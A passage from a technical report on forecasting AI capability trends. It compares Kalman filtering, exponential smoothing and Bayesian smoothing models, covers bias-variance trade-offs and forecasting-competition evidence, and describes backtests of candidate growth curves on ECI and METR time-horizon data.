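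The same rule works for a series with a fixed slope, once the forecaster subtracts the slope. Suppose a record ECI score comes in six points above the forecast, as Claude Fable 5.2's did against Epoch's line. With q = 1 the estimated level should rise by 3.7 points, with q = 0.1 by 1.6, and with q = 0.01 by 0.6. Rearranging the formula gives q = α²/(1 − α), the value of q that a forecaster implicitly assumes by choosing α. A weight of 0.5 is right if the variance of the drift is half the variance of the noise.

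The weight α also determines how quickly uncertainty grows as forecasts reach further ahead. Nau gives the standard error of a forecast k periods ahead as √(1 + (k − 1)·α²) times the standard error for one period ahead. Four periods ahead, the multiplier is 1.46 for α = 0.62 and only 1.01 for α = 0.10. A forecaster who treats surprises as noise, and so chooses a low α, is therefore also claiming that forecasts several periods ahead are almost as accurate as the forecast for the next period. For a trending series, uncertainty about the slope adds to the error.

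If the slope also drifts, with its own variance, the Kalman filter converges to Holt's method in the same way, and the two drift variances determine α and β. So for a long, evenly spaced series with normal noise of known and constant size, the Bayesian method and exponential smoothing with the right weights give the same forecasts.

### Where the two methods part

With few observations, the Kalman filter's weights have not yet settled. If the filter starts with no prior information about the level and q is 0.1, the weights on the second to fifth values are 0.52, 0.38, 0.33 and 0.30, and they eventually fall to 0.27. The weights take longer to settle when q is smaller. At q = 0.01, the eighth value still gets a weight of 0.15, compared with a final weight of 0.10. Simple smoothing that used the final weight throughout and took the first value as its starting level would do badly here, because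 the first value would still make up 50% of the estimate after eight values, compared with 11% in the Kalman filter. Fitting the starting level as an extra parameter reduces the problem but uses up data.

The Kalman filter and exponential smoothing also differ in how they handle the irregular release dates of AI models. The hidden level has more time to drift over a long gap, so the Kalman filter adds σ²η once for each period that has passed. With q = 0.1, the usual weight of 0.27 rises to 0.40 after a gap of four periods and falls to 0.21 for a second model released on the same day as the first. Exponential smoothing has no built-in rule for this. Gardner describes a correction by David Wright that weights observations by their actual age. Critics called the correction ad hoc, but their much more elaborate method gave about the same results on the two series they tried, so uneven dates alone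 are a weak reason to switch from exponential smoothing.

Known error bars are a better reason to use a Kalman filter instead of exponential smoothing. The filter can use a different noise variance, σ²ε, for each observation, and forecasters can calculate these variances from the intervals METR publishes. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks, the standard deviation is about 0.54 doublings, and the wider interval for Opus 4.6 implies about 0.95. Suppose the variance of the forecaster's belief before each measurement is 0.2 squared doublings. The filter then gives the Opus 4.5 result a weight of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.29) = 0.41 and the Opus 4.6 result a weight of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.90) = 0.18. Exponential smoothing would give both the same weight, although the second is much less informative. A Bayesian model can also use a result such as "at least 16 hours" directly, through the probability that the true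 horizon exceeds 16 hours, whereas a smoothing rule needs a single number.

The filter cannot detect errors that all the horizons share, such as those from slow human timings. Unless the forecaster adds the shared error to the model, the filter absorbs it into the level and gives a variance that is too small.

#### Priors

A prior lets the forecaster include evidence from outside the series and weight it by its reliability. In the one-year ECI example with a noise of three points, the slope has a standard error of 3.2 points a year. Suppose the measured slope is 20, and the forecaster's prior, based on earlier years, is centred on 14 with a standard deviation of 3. The same inverse-variance average gives the data a weight of 9/(9 + 10.2) = 0.47 and puts the estimate at 16.8. A vaguer prior, with a standard deviation of 10, would give 19.4. With only a year of data, the prior can matter as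 much as the data, so two forecasters can reasonably disagree about the same chart. Holt's method also needs a starting slope, but the smoothing weights determine how fast that slope's influence fades, regardless of how well supported it was.

#### Heavy tails and unknown variances

With normal noise, a forecast error of twelve points moves the estimated level exactly twice as far as an error of six. This makes the estimate too sensitive to occasional wild values, such as those from a failed test run or an AI model that happened to suit one benchmark. The usual remedy is to replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails. Its degrees of freedom, ν, control how heavy the tails are. When ν is above about 20, the distribution is practically normal, and when ν is 1, very large errors are common.

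*Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing* (Long, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2024) describes this distribution as equivalent to normal noise whose variance differs randomly from one observation to the next. The model then estimates how noisy each observation probably was. For a value that lies z scale units from the level, the effective noise variance is the usual one multiplied by (ν + z²)/(ν + 1). With ν = 4, a value one unit away keeps its usual variance, and a value four units away has an effective variance four times as large. The model therefore gives extreme values less weight, so the forecaster doesn't have to delete them.

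The drawback is a slower response to real change, since the first value after a jump looks like an outlier. A jump becomes the better explanation only when the next values are also high.

Uncertainty about the variances has the opposite effect. The formula for α needs q, which is hard to estimate from a short series. A forecaster using exponential smoothing typically picks the α that would have minimized past errors and then treats it as known. In Nau's example, with 99 observations, any α from 0.2 to 0.5 did about equally well. A Bayesian model can instead average over the possible values, weighting each by how well it has predicted the data so far.

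The invented series of time horizons can show how this works. Subtracting the steady 0.7 doublings a quarter leaves 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.6. We assume a noise standard deviation of 0.25 doublings and run three Kalman filters side by side, with q at 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and equal starting probabilities.

| q | Probability after four values | Probability after five values | Rise above the old trend, in doublings |
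|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 38% | 35% | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 42% | 33% | 0.13 |

The first four values stay close to the line and favour a slow drift. A slow drift explains the fifth less well, so the probability of a fast drift rises, and the three probabilities end up almost equal. This shift increases the weight on the fifth value, so the averaged estimate of the level rises by 0.22 doublings, compared with 0.19 under the earlier probabilities. Five values are too few to distinguish a q of 1 from a q of 0.01, although these imply weights of 0.62 and 0.10.

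A Bayesian model may discount a large surprise or give it extra weight, depending on what the forecaster assumes. The surprise is probably an error if the model allows for heavy-tailed noise, and probably a real change if it allows for faster drift. A model can include both possibilities, but one new value provides little evidence to distinguish them, so the result depends mostly on the priors.

Shephard lets q itself change over time. His method runs a thousand or more Kalman filters in parallel, randomly adjusts each filter's variances in every period, and regularly replaces the filters that have predicted badly with copies of those that have predicted well. He puts the prior on q and the overall noise level instead of on the two variances separately. A change of units, such as from doublings to factors of ten, rescales both variances but does not change q. When Shephard applied the model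 to 58 years of quarterly US inflation figures, the speed at which q changes was still very uncertain, with an 80% range from about 0.09 to 0.55. No AI series is nearly that long, so a forecaster who lets q vary in one is relying on the prior for how fast q changes.

### A full Bayesian smoothing model

*Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that combines several of these features. Smyl and colleagues designed it for fast-growing, volatile series from technology businesses, and their leading example is the quarterly revenue of Amazon Web Services. That revenue has grown faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, and its fluctuations have grown less than proportionally. Holt's method forecasts such a series too low when applied to the original values. Taking logs is the usual remedy, but Smyl and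 colleagues warn that it often makes forecasts explode. Another option is smoothing with a multiplicative trend, which grows by a constant factor, but OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* leaves it out because it tends to forecast poorly.

The forecast for the next period is the sum of three terms:

ŷₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ + γ·ℓₜ^ρ + λ·bₜ

The first term is the smoothed level. The second is the global trend, whose parameters γ and ρ are the same for the whole series. The shape of the growth depends on ρ. At ρ = 0 the series gains a fixed amount γ each period and grows linearly, at ρ = 0.5 it grows roughly as the square of time, and at ρ = 1 it gains a fixed percentage each period and grows exponentially. If the global trend adds 10 per period when the series stands at 100, then when the series reaches 400 it adds 10 if ρ = 0, 20 if ρ = 0.5, and 40 if ρ = 1. A negative ρ makes growth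 slow down, much as damping does. The third term is a local trend, which follows recent changes of slope as in Holt's method, but scaled by a factor λ that is almost always between 0 and 1.

The level and the local trend follow familiar updating rules, except that the level averages the new value with the old level alone and not with the forecast:

ℓₜ₊₁ = α·yₜ₊₁ + (1 − α)·ℓₜ

bₜ₊₁ = β·(ℓₜ₊₁ − ℓₜ) + (1 − β)·bₜ

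Errors around the forecast follow Student's t, and their scale grows with the forecast:

scale = σ·ŷₜ₊₁^τ + ξ

At τ = 0 the errors stay the same size, and at τ = 1 they are roughly proportional to the quantity, as on a log scale. The positive constant ξ sets a minimum error size. Fitting τ to the data shows how strongly the noise grows with the quantity, which a forecaster would otherwise assume in advance by picking a linear or a log scale.

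| Parameter | What it controls | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| γ, λ | Strength of the global and local trends | Cauchy: bell-shaped, with very heavy tails |
| ρ | Shape of the global trend, from −0.5 to 1 | Uniform |
| α, β | Smoothing weights, from 0 to 1 | Beta, a flexible distribution on that range |
| ν | Heaviness of the error tails | Uniform over a chosen range |
| σ, ξ | Size of the errors and their minimum | Half-Cauchy: the positive half of a Cauchy |
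| τ | Growth of the errors with the forecast, from 0 to 1 | Uniform |

The equations have no exact solution, so the software draws thousands of parameter sets from the posterior, the distribution that combines priors and data. It then simulates the series forward with random errors and takes the forecast and its interval from the percentiles of the simulated paths. The interval includes uncertainty about the parameters as well as future noise. The process took an average of 50 seconds for a yearly series, compared with about a hundredth of a second for ordinary exponential smoothing. Long and colleagues later cut the time roughly tenfold with a sampler written for this model, but even the slow version is fast enough for a handful of AI series.

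It is less clear whether the model suits AI data. Applied to time horizons in minutes, it can represent anything from slowing to exponential growth, but not a doubling time that keeps getting shorter, because ρ stops at 1. Applied to the logarithm of the horizon, it can also represent a shortening doubling time, but the result depends on the unit. Changing minutes to seconds adds a constant to every log value, which changes ℓ^ρ and the fitted curve. The ECI has the same problem because its zero point is arbitrary. Between 130 and 174 the level rises by only a third, so linear and exponential growth would look much alike, and a different zero point would change how much they differ.

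The model also treats observations as evenly spaced, and it has ten parameters, counting the starting slope. The shortest series that Smyl and colleagues tested had 20 values, while Epoch's line for reasoning models is based on 13. Smyl and colleagues caution that the choice of priors can substantially affect results when the sample is small. They provide default priors, but users can choose tighter ones. A forecaster with good reasons to expect near-exponential growth could concentrate the prior for ρ near 1. With 13 values, that choice of prior would probably affect a two-year forecast more than the next record score would.

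## Which methods forecast better at which noise level

A flexible model can follow a bend that a straight line would miss, but it can also fit the noise. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the bend relative to the noise, and for simple curves a forecaster can calculate this. Forecasting competitions and tests on past data show how well the calculation applies to real series.

### When an extra parameter pays

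Suppose the next value is y = f + e, where f is the true trend on that date and e is noise with variance σ². A model fitted to past data gives the forecast F. Different noise in the past would have given a different F, so F has an average, F̄, over all the noise that might have occurred. The forecast error then splits into three parts:

y − F = e + (f − F̄) + (F̄ − F)

The new noise is independent of the old, and F̄ − F averages zero, so the cross-products vanish when we square both sides and take averages:

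average squared error = σ² + (f − F̄)² + variance of F

A forecast's expected squared error is the sum of three terms: the noise in the future observation, the squared bias, and the variance. No method can reduce the noise. Bias is the systematic error of a model that is too rigid to follow the trend, and variance measures how much past noise moves the forecast. An extra parameter usually reduces the bias and increases the variance. A higher smoothing weight α does the same.

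Take ten evenly spaced ECI scores over three years, with a true trend of y = a + bt + ct² and c = 1. The yearly growth then rises by two points each year, for instance from 11 points a year at the start to 17 at the end. A straight line sets c to zero, and a quadratic estimates it. The standard error of that estimate comes from the same kind of formula as the standard error of a slope:

SE = σ / √Σq², where q = (t − t̄)² minus the average of (t − t̄)² over the ten dates

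The variable q is the part of t² that a straight line cannot fit. For these ten dates Σq² is 6.52, so the standard error is 0.39σ.

On a future date with value q\*, the straight line misses by c·q\* on average, so its squared bias is c²·q\*². The quadratic has no bias, but its extra variance is SE²·q\*². Both terms contain q\*², so the comparison doesn't depend on how far ahead the forecast is. The quadratic forecasts better only if the extra parameter's true size exceeds its standard error, which here requires a σ below 2.55 points. Epoch's prediction interval implied a standard deviation of about 2.9 for the ECI, so a bend of this size would be slightly too small to be worth estimating from ten scores.

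A Bayesian quadratic lies between the two. It takes a weighted average of the estimated c and the prior mean, giving the estimate a weight of s²/(s² + SE²), where s is the prior's standard deviation. The table shows the average squared error in c and the typical error (the root mean square) of a forecast one year after the last score. The forecast errors include the noise in the new score.

| Model | Squared error in c, σ = 1 | Squared error in c, σ = 4 | Forecast error in points, σ = 1 | Forecast error in points, σ = 4 |
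|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Free quadratic | 0.15 | 2.45 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| Bayesian quadratic, prior mean 0, SD 1 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Bayesian quadratic, prior mean −3, SD 1 | 0.40 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 16 |

At σ = 4, for example, the variance of the estimated c is 2.45, so the data get a weight of 1/(1 + 2.45) = 0.29. With a prior mean of zero, the Bayesian estimate averages 0.29 instead of the true value of 1, which gives a squared bias of 0.50. Its variance is 0.29² × 2.45 = 0.21, so its mean squared error is 0.71.

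The choice of prior matters more when noise is high. When noise is low, the free quadratic is nearly as good as the Bayesian quadratic with a good prior, and even the bad prior does limited harm. When noise is high, the good prior cuts the squared error in c by 71% compared with the free quadratic, while the bad prior more than triples it.

A prior improves on the free quadratic fit if its mean lies within √(2s² + SE²) of the true value, where s is the prior's standard deviation and SE is the free fit's standard error. With s = 1, that distance is 1.5 at σ = 1 and 2.1 at σ = 4. The prior centred on −3 misses the true value by 4, so it does worse than the free fit at both noise levels. The main protection against a badly centred prior is a standard deviation that reflects the forecaster's actual uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 3, the same prior would have a squared error of about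 2.25 at σ = 4, slightly better than the free fit.

The rule for adding a parameter depends on the true curvature c, which the forecaster can only estimate. Noise inflates the square of the estimate, which averages c² + SE². Correcting for this doubles the threshold for the squared estimate, so the forecaster should add the parameter only when the estimated curvature exceeds about 1.4 standard errors in either direction. At σ = 4, that would happen in only about a quarter of samples. In those samples the estimate is above 2.2 or below −2.2, more than twice the size of the true curvature, so the forecaster would adopt the quadratic when it is most misleading.

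### A fitted line or the last value

Equally simple methods can also differ in how well they handle noise, depending on its kind as well as its amount. A fitted line averages over all the scores, while last value plus average growth, the alternative from the start of the report, starts from the newest score. The next table gives each method's average squared error in forecasting the true value a year ahead. The forecasts again use ten points over three years, but the underlying trend is now straight. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ per score. Process noise consists of independent, lasting shifts whose total over a year has a standard deviation of K.

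| Method | From measurement noise | From process noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 0.78σ² | 1.75K² |
| Last value plus average growth | 1.89σ² | 1.33K² |

A forecast that starts from the last value includes that value's measurement error, but it also includes every lasting shift so far. Adding up each row shows that the fitted line forecasts better if σ is more than about 0.6 times K. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implied measurement noise of about 0.54 doublings. If METR's time horizons have noise of that size, starting from the last value would forecast better only if lasting shifts exceeded about 0.9 doublings a year.

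Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the last-value method on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and milk. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks n have a standard deviation of K and never fade. The method estimates μ as the average of the m most recent yearly changes. Its forecasts go wrong in two ways. New shocks add K² to the variance each year, and an error in the estimated drift, with variance K²/m, grows in proportion to the horizon. For a forecast τ years ahead,

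average squared error = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the growth rate causes most of the error. The record-setting reasoning models on the ECI cover only about two years, so a forecast three years ahead would have an average squared error of K² × (3 + 4.5), or a standard error of 2.7K, with 60% of the variance coming from the growth rate. Estimating K from the same few changes adds further uncertainty.

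Farmer and Lafond tested the method from each possible date in each series, fitting the model to the previous five yearly changes and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. On average the random walk was more accurate than a fitted line, especially over short horizons, which suggests that much of the noise in these series consisted of lasting changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would give.

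The likely cause is that shocks in neighbouring years resemble each other. A more general model allows for this by adding a fraction, θ, of last year's shock to this year's change. Separate estimates of θ for each technology were highly erratic. Eight reached the limits of +1 or −1, and the rest averaged 0.27. Farmer and Lafond therefore used a single value for all technologies, 0.63, which matched the observed errors well. They accepted some bias because the separate estimates would have added too much variance. A forecaster with one short AI series would also get an unreliable estimate of θ, and could use a value from other technologies instead of assuming that shocks are independent. In Farmer and Lafond's data, assuming independence made forecast intervals about 30% too narrow.

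Errors also fell as the length of the history used, m, rose from 4 to 16 years, roughly as expected if each technology's growth rate is stable. The series include several clear breaks of trend, but these were not large or common enough for old data to make forecasts worse on average. Even after 33 years in which solar module prices had fallen by about 10% a year, the method gave a probability of roughly 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

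Farmer and Lafond's study of simple forecasting comes closest to the situation of AI forecasters, because many of its series have only 15 or 20 values and they forecast far ahead. But they tested one simple method in detail and did not compare it with smoothing or Bayesian models. They also excluded 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their whole history, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. They report that removing various data did not change their basic results.

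AI time horizons also grow faster than anything in the sample. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest case, fell by 57% a year, while the horizon has grown almost sevenfold a year since 2023. Faster technologies were noisier, with K equal to about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement on a log scale. If that link extended to time horizons, lasting shifts would be about 2.1 doublings a year, and forecasting from the last value would easily beat using a fitted line. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it shows that the cost record does not justify treating AI noise as mostly measurement error without checking.

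### What the forecasting competitions found

The M-Competitions, which the statistician Spyros Makridakis began four decades ago, test many forecasting methods on the same time series, mostly from business and economics. Entrants receive only the early part of each series, and the organisers score their forecasts against the later values.

Simple methods did very well in the early forecasting competitions. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) compares the average percentage errors of the simple and complex entries. In the first competition, in 1982, two simple methods had errors 34% lower than the complex methods across 1,001 series. One repeated the last value and the other was simple exponential smoothing, both after seasonal adjustment. In the second competition, the simple methods' errors were 27% lower, though five of the seven "complex" entries were human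 experts. In the third, M3, they were less than 1% lower across 3,003 series.

Green and Armstrong suggest that the lead shrank because entrants had learned that simple methods are hard to beat and submitted fewer complex ones. The measure also favours simple methods, because it compares a few selected ones with the average of all the complex ones, including the failures, which a forecaster choosing a complex model would try to avoid.

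The fourth competition, M4, had more mixed results. It tested 61 methods on 100,000 series and also scored prediction intervals (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M4 Competition*). According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than the benchmark, an average of three smoothing forecasts. Only one of them beat a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change. But the winning entry, a complex method that combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, had errors close to 10% lower than the benchmark (Smyl, 2020, *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*). The two most accurate methods also had 95% intervals of about the right width, which the organisers had not seen any method achieve before.

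M4 does not show that such a hybrid would help with AI trends, because the competition supplied 100,000 series to learn from and an AI forecaster has only a handful. The competition series are also evenly spaced, unlike a frontier series. The results are still evidence against fitting a neural network to a dozen ECI scores.

#### The case for simplicity

Green and Armstrong went beyond the competitions and collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. The simple method was about as accurate or more accurate in 84% of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. For extrapolation alone, the simple method did as well or better in 51 of 62 comparisons. Two of the papers tested elaborate growth curves in marketing and found them no more accurate than simple extrapolation.

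These figures depend on an unusual definition of "simple". Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. Exponential smoothing with a damped trend therefore counts as simple, though it has more parameters than a straight line, and Bayesian methods count as complex because most people find them hard to follow. So the review doesn't directly test the bias-variance rule, and the two reviewers call their own assessments crude.

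They also found no evidence that Bayesian methods forecast better than well-tested simple ones. The largest test they cite is the 1982 competition, in which simple exponential smoothing had errors 12.4% lower than the Bayesian entry's across 997 series. The later M-Competitions they cover had no Bayesian entry. This is weak evidence against today's Bayesian models, which can use heavy-tailed noise and flexible trends that were impractical to fit in 1982. The review also doesn't sort its comparisons by noise or series length, so we can infer little from its 27% average about a series of 13 record-setting models.

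### The same model fitted two ways

More recent results, however, favor a sophisticated model, the ten-parameter Bayesian smoothing model described earlier as the local and global trend model. Smyl and colleagues tested it on the M3 series and measured errors as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value. On the 645 yearly series, its error was 15.2%, compared with 16.4% for the best entrant in the original competition and 17.0% for software that automatically chooses among exponential smoothing methods.

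The study's comparison of two ways to fit a model is more informative for AI forecasters. Smyl and colleagues fitted both the same equations and Holt's method conventionally, with one best set of parameters, and by Bayesian averaging. The table gives the percentage errors for the yearly series, which have 20 to 47 values, and for 174 longer series with 71 to 104 values.

| Model | Yearly series, conventional | Yearly series, Bayesian | Longer series, conventional | Longer series, Bayesian |
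|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt's method | 18.72 | 15.94 | 4.77 | 4.71 |
| Local and global trend | 21.49 | 15.18 | 5.01 | 4.25 |

In both groups, the more flexible model forecast worse than Holt's method with a conventional fit but better with a Bayesian fit. The Bayesian fit helped more on the short series, where it cut the flexible model's error by 29% and that of Holt's method by 15%. On the longer series, the reductions were 15% and 1%, and the Bayesian version of Holt's method did worse than the conventional one on a second error measure. This is roughly what we would expect from the curvature example, because parameters estimated from few values have large standard errors and gain most from a prior. However, the two groups of series also differ in ways other than length, and part of the flexible model's poor score with the conventional fit may come from numerical problems, since the software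 used a fitting routine made for ordinary smoothing models.

Because each forecast covers the last six values, the shortest yearly series leave only 14 for fitting, about as many as Epoch's 13 reasoning models. But Smyl and colleagues say they designed their model to perform well on the M3 data, whose outcomes had been public for two decades. Its scores therefore don't come from a blind test, unlike those of the original entrants.

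If forecast intervals are right, only 1% of values should fall above the 99th percentile. On the yearly series, 8% did with the automatically chosen smoothing methods and about 3% with the local and global trend model. A forecaster relying on the smoothing intervals would have seen a supposed one-in-a-hundred jump about once in every twelve forecasts. Most of the gain in forecast accuracy came from the flexible trend, since replacing the heavy-tailed errors with normal ones raised the yearly forecast error only from 15.2% to 15.4%.

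### Comparisons by noise level

These results are all averages over series with very different amounts of noise. *Horses for courses in demand forecasting* tested how seven features of a series, including its trend, length and randomness, affect the accuracy of 14 methods. For products that sell steadily, randomness and irregular cycles reduced accuracy the most. This confirms that noisy series are harder to forecast, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian method becomes more accurate than smoothing above some level of noise.

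A comparison from the chip industry is closer to AI in subject. Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Human Vs. Machines*, forecast monthly sales in 110 categories of semiconductors three months ahead, over test periods from 2018 to 2023. Their methods included simple exponential smoothing, a family of smoothing methods with trends and seasons, and a Gaussian process, which is a Bayesian model that places its prior on whole curves instead of on a few parameters. The table shows average errors relative to those of the industry's statistics body, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than that body's forecasts had.

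| Method | Squared error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| Smoothing with trend and season | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 1.20 | 1.08 |

The Gaussian process looks clearly better on squared error but no better on percentage error. Squared errors in dollars give most of the weight to the largest product categories, so its advantage probably came from a few of those. A forecaster who cares about proportional error, as on a log scale, would have little reason to prefer it. Steinmeister and Pauly also found that series length made no difference to how the methods compared, but even their "short" series averaged 222 monthly values.

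None of these studies compares Bayesian and smoothing methods on AI data at different noise levels. A forecaster can make that comparison for a single series by simulation, much as Farmer and Lafond did to check their error formula. The forecaster generates many artificial series with the same length, trend and noise as the real one, applies each method to all of them, and scores the forecasts against the values that follow. The simulation should cover several plausible noise levels and include some series whose trend bends or breaks, because a method that does best on straight trends may do badly on these.

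## Comparing candidate curves on capability data

A simulation shows which method forecasts best when the trend has a known shape, but not which shape the real trend has. To investigate the real shape, forecasters fit several candidate curves to the recorded values and score each one. The ranking often depends on how the curves are scored, and two public disputes about AI trends began with a doubtful scoring rule.

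### Why a close fit is weak evidence

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, whether or not the extra parameters describe anything real. Suppose n points scatter around a trend with noise variance σ², and a curve with k parameters has the right shape. After fitting, the average squared residual is

σ²·(1 − k/n)

because the curve has bent towards the noise in those particular points. New values on the same dates would contain new noise, and the curve would miss them by an average squared error of

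σ²·(1 + k/n)

With 13 points, going from two parameters to four lowers the expected mean squared error on the fitted points from 0.85σ² to 0.69σ², but raises it on new observations at the same dates from 1.15σ² to 1.31σ². The gap is wider for future dates, where errors in the slope and curvature build up.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by charging a penalty for each parameter:

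BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

Here L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the curve. A lower BIC is better. If the errors are normal and of constant size, and we leave out terms that are the same for every curve, the formula becomes

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

where RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. An extra parameter reduces the first term and adds ln n to the second. With 13 points, it lowers the BIC only if it cuts the RSS by at least 18%. That is a fairly low bar, since a useless quadratic term would clear it by chance in about one sample in six.

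In the earlier example of ten ECI scores with a slight bend, BIC is usually lower for the curve that forecasts better. With typical residuals, it is lower by 5 for the quadratic when the noise is one ECI point, and lower by 0.5 for the straight line when the noise is four ECI points.

BIC works less well on very short series. The invented series of quarterly time horizons had the values 0, 0.8, 1.3, 2.1 and 3.4, in doublings above one hour. A straight line leaves an RSS of 0.187 and a quadratic leaves 0.066, so BIC is 3.6 points lower for the quadratic. If both curves were equally probable beforehand, a difference of d points corresponds to odds of roughly e^(d/2), or about six to one for the quadratic here. But this approximation assumes many more than five data points.

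### Backtesting step by step

A backtest fits a curve to early data only and scores its forecasts against later data. In the expanding-window version, the forecaster repeats this from a series of dates:

1. Choose a minimum training set that is long enough to fit every candidate curve.
2. Fit each curve to the training set and forecast the later values within a chosen period, such as six months.
3. Calculate each curve's root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.
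4. Add the next value to the training set, refit every curve and forecast again, until no later values remain.
5. Average each curve's errors over all the rounds.

The five invented values allow two rounds.

| Training set | Later values | Line: forecasts | Line: RMSE | Quadratic: forecasts | Quadratic: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters 1 to 3 | 2.1, 3.4 | 2.00, 2.65 | 0.54 | 1.50, 1.40 | 1.48 |
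| Quarters 1 to 4 | 3.4 | 2.75 | 0.65 | 2.75 | 0.65 |
| Average | | | 0.59 | | 1.06 |

This ranking is the reverse of the one from BIC. In the first round, the quadratic passes exactly through all three points, so it fits their noise as a downward bend and forecasts that the horizon will shrink. In the second, the four points happen to show no curvature, so the two curves coincide. The line's advantage therefore comes entirely from the first round, which shows why the minimum training set needs more points than the most flexible curve has parameters.

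Ten rounds of a backtest contain much less evidence than ten separate forecasts would, because the training sets overlap and the same later values serve as outcomes in several rounds. The analyst also chooses the candidate curves after seeing the whole series, so a backtest removes hindsight from the fitted parameters but not from the choice of candidates.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

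The most thorough published backtest of AI capability trends is Epoch AI's April 2026 study. It found acceleration on three of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index of mathematical ability that Epoch built for the study. It did not find acceleration on the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch needed the two new indices because individual benchmarks cover too narrow a range of ability. For the mathematics index, it used the same kind of logistic curve as for the ECI, but fitted one to each question instead of each benchmark:

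p = σ(a·(θ − b))

Here p is the chance that a model of ability θ answers correctly, b is the question's difficulty and a is the steepness of its curve. Fitting all the questions together puts every model on one scale, even if no two models took exactly the same tests.

Epoch then fitted eight curves to each metric, with time t in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Rate of progress |
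|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | 2 | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 | Constant within each group |
| Line with optional break | A single line, or a trend with one breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC | 2, or 4 with a break | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | 3 | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 3 | Rises by the same amount each year |
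| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | 4 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·eᶜᵗ | 3 | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For time horizons, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. Any upward-bending curve listed below the straight line in the table means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

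Each curve needed at least four or five initial points, so the first training sets ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch measured the forecast error for the next model and for all models within three, six, nine and twelve months. It chose the six-month error as its main score in advance so that it couldn't pick the period with the neatest result. Six months was a compromise between forecasting meaningfully far ahead and working with data that covered a short span.

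#### Checks on the ranking

The selection of data could also affect the ranking, so Epoch prepared four versions of each metric. One includes only models that set a record on release, and another includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two convert the records into daily values, either by holding the best score constant until a model beats it or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. Daily values keep a month with many records from counting for more than a month with few. The straight-line version also removes the flat steps between records, which can make a faster release schedule look like faster progress.

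Epoch tested how fragile each ranking was by dropping one model at a time, or one continuous tenth of the daily series, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. In a series of 20 models or fewer, dropping a single influential model is enough to bring another curve into the set. Epoch describes the check as approximate, not a formal test.

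#### What the backtest found

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single line forecast best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch's possible explanations include the shortage of early data and the fact that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions.

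On each of the first three metrics, several upward-bending curves also scored close to the best, so Epoch concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The study is therefore much better evidence that progress sped up than evidence of which curve it now follows. Two straight lines imply growth will continue at the new rate, whereas a quadratic implies it will keep accelerating.

A six-month score is a weak test of that difference. In the ten-score ECI example, a straight line that ignores the bend is off by an average of about three points six months after the last score, which is roughly the size of the noise. After two years it is off by 11 points. Two curves can therefore score equally well in the backtest and still give very different forecasts for the dates that interest most forecasters.

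The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, so nobody fitting curves that June could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models. Epoch points out that the "reasoning model" label covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more computation at run time and heavier use of reinforcement learning. None of the eight candidate curves is an S-curve, and the smooth curved ones can bend only upwards, so the study does not test whether progress is levelling off.

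### An earlier backtest with bounded scores

Before Epoch's study, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a backtest to choose among six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. These scores cannot exceed 100%, so an S-curve is the natural choice. The open question was what to put on the horizontal axis.

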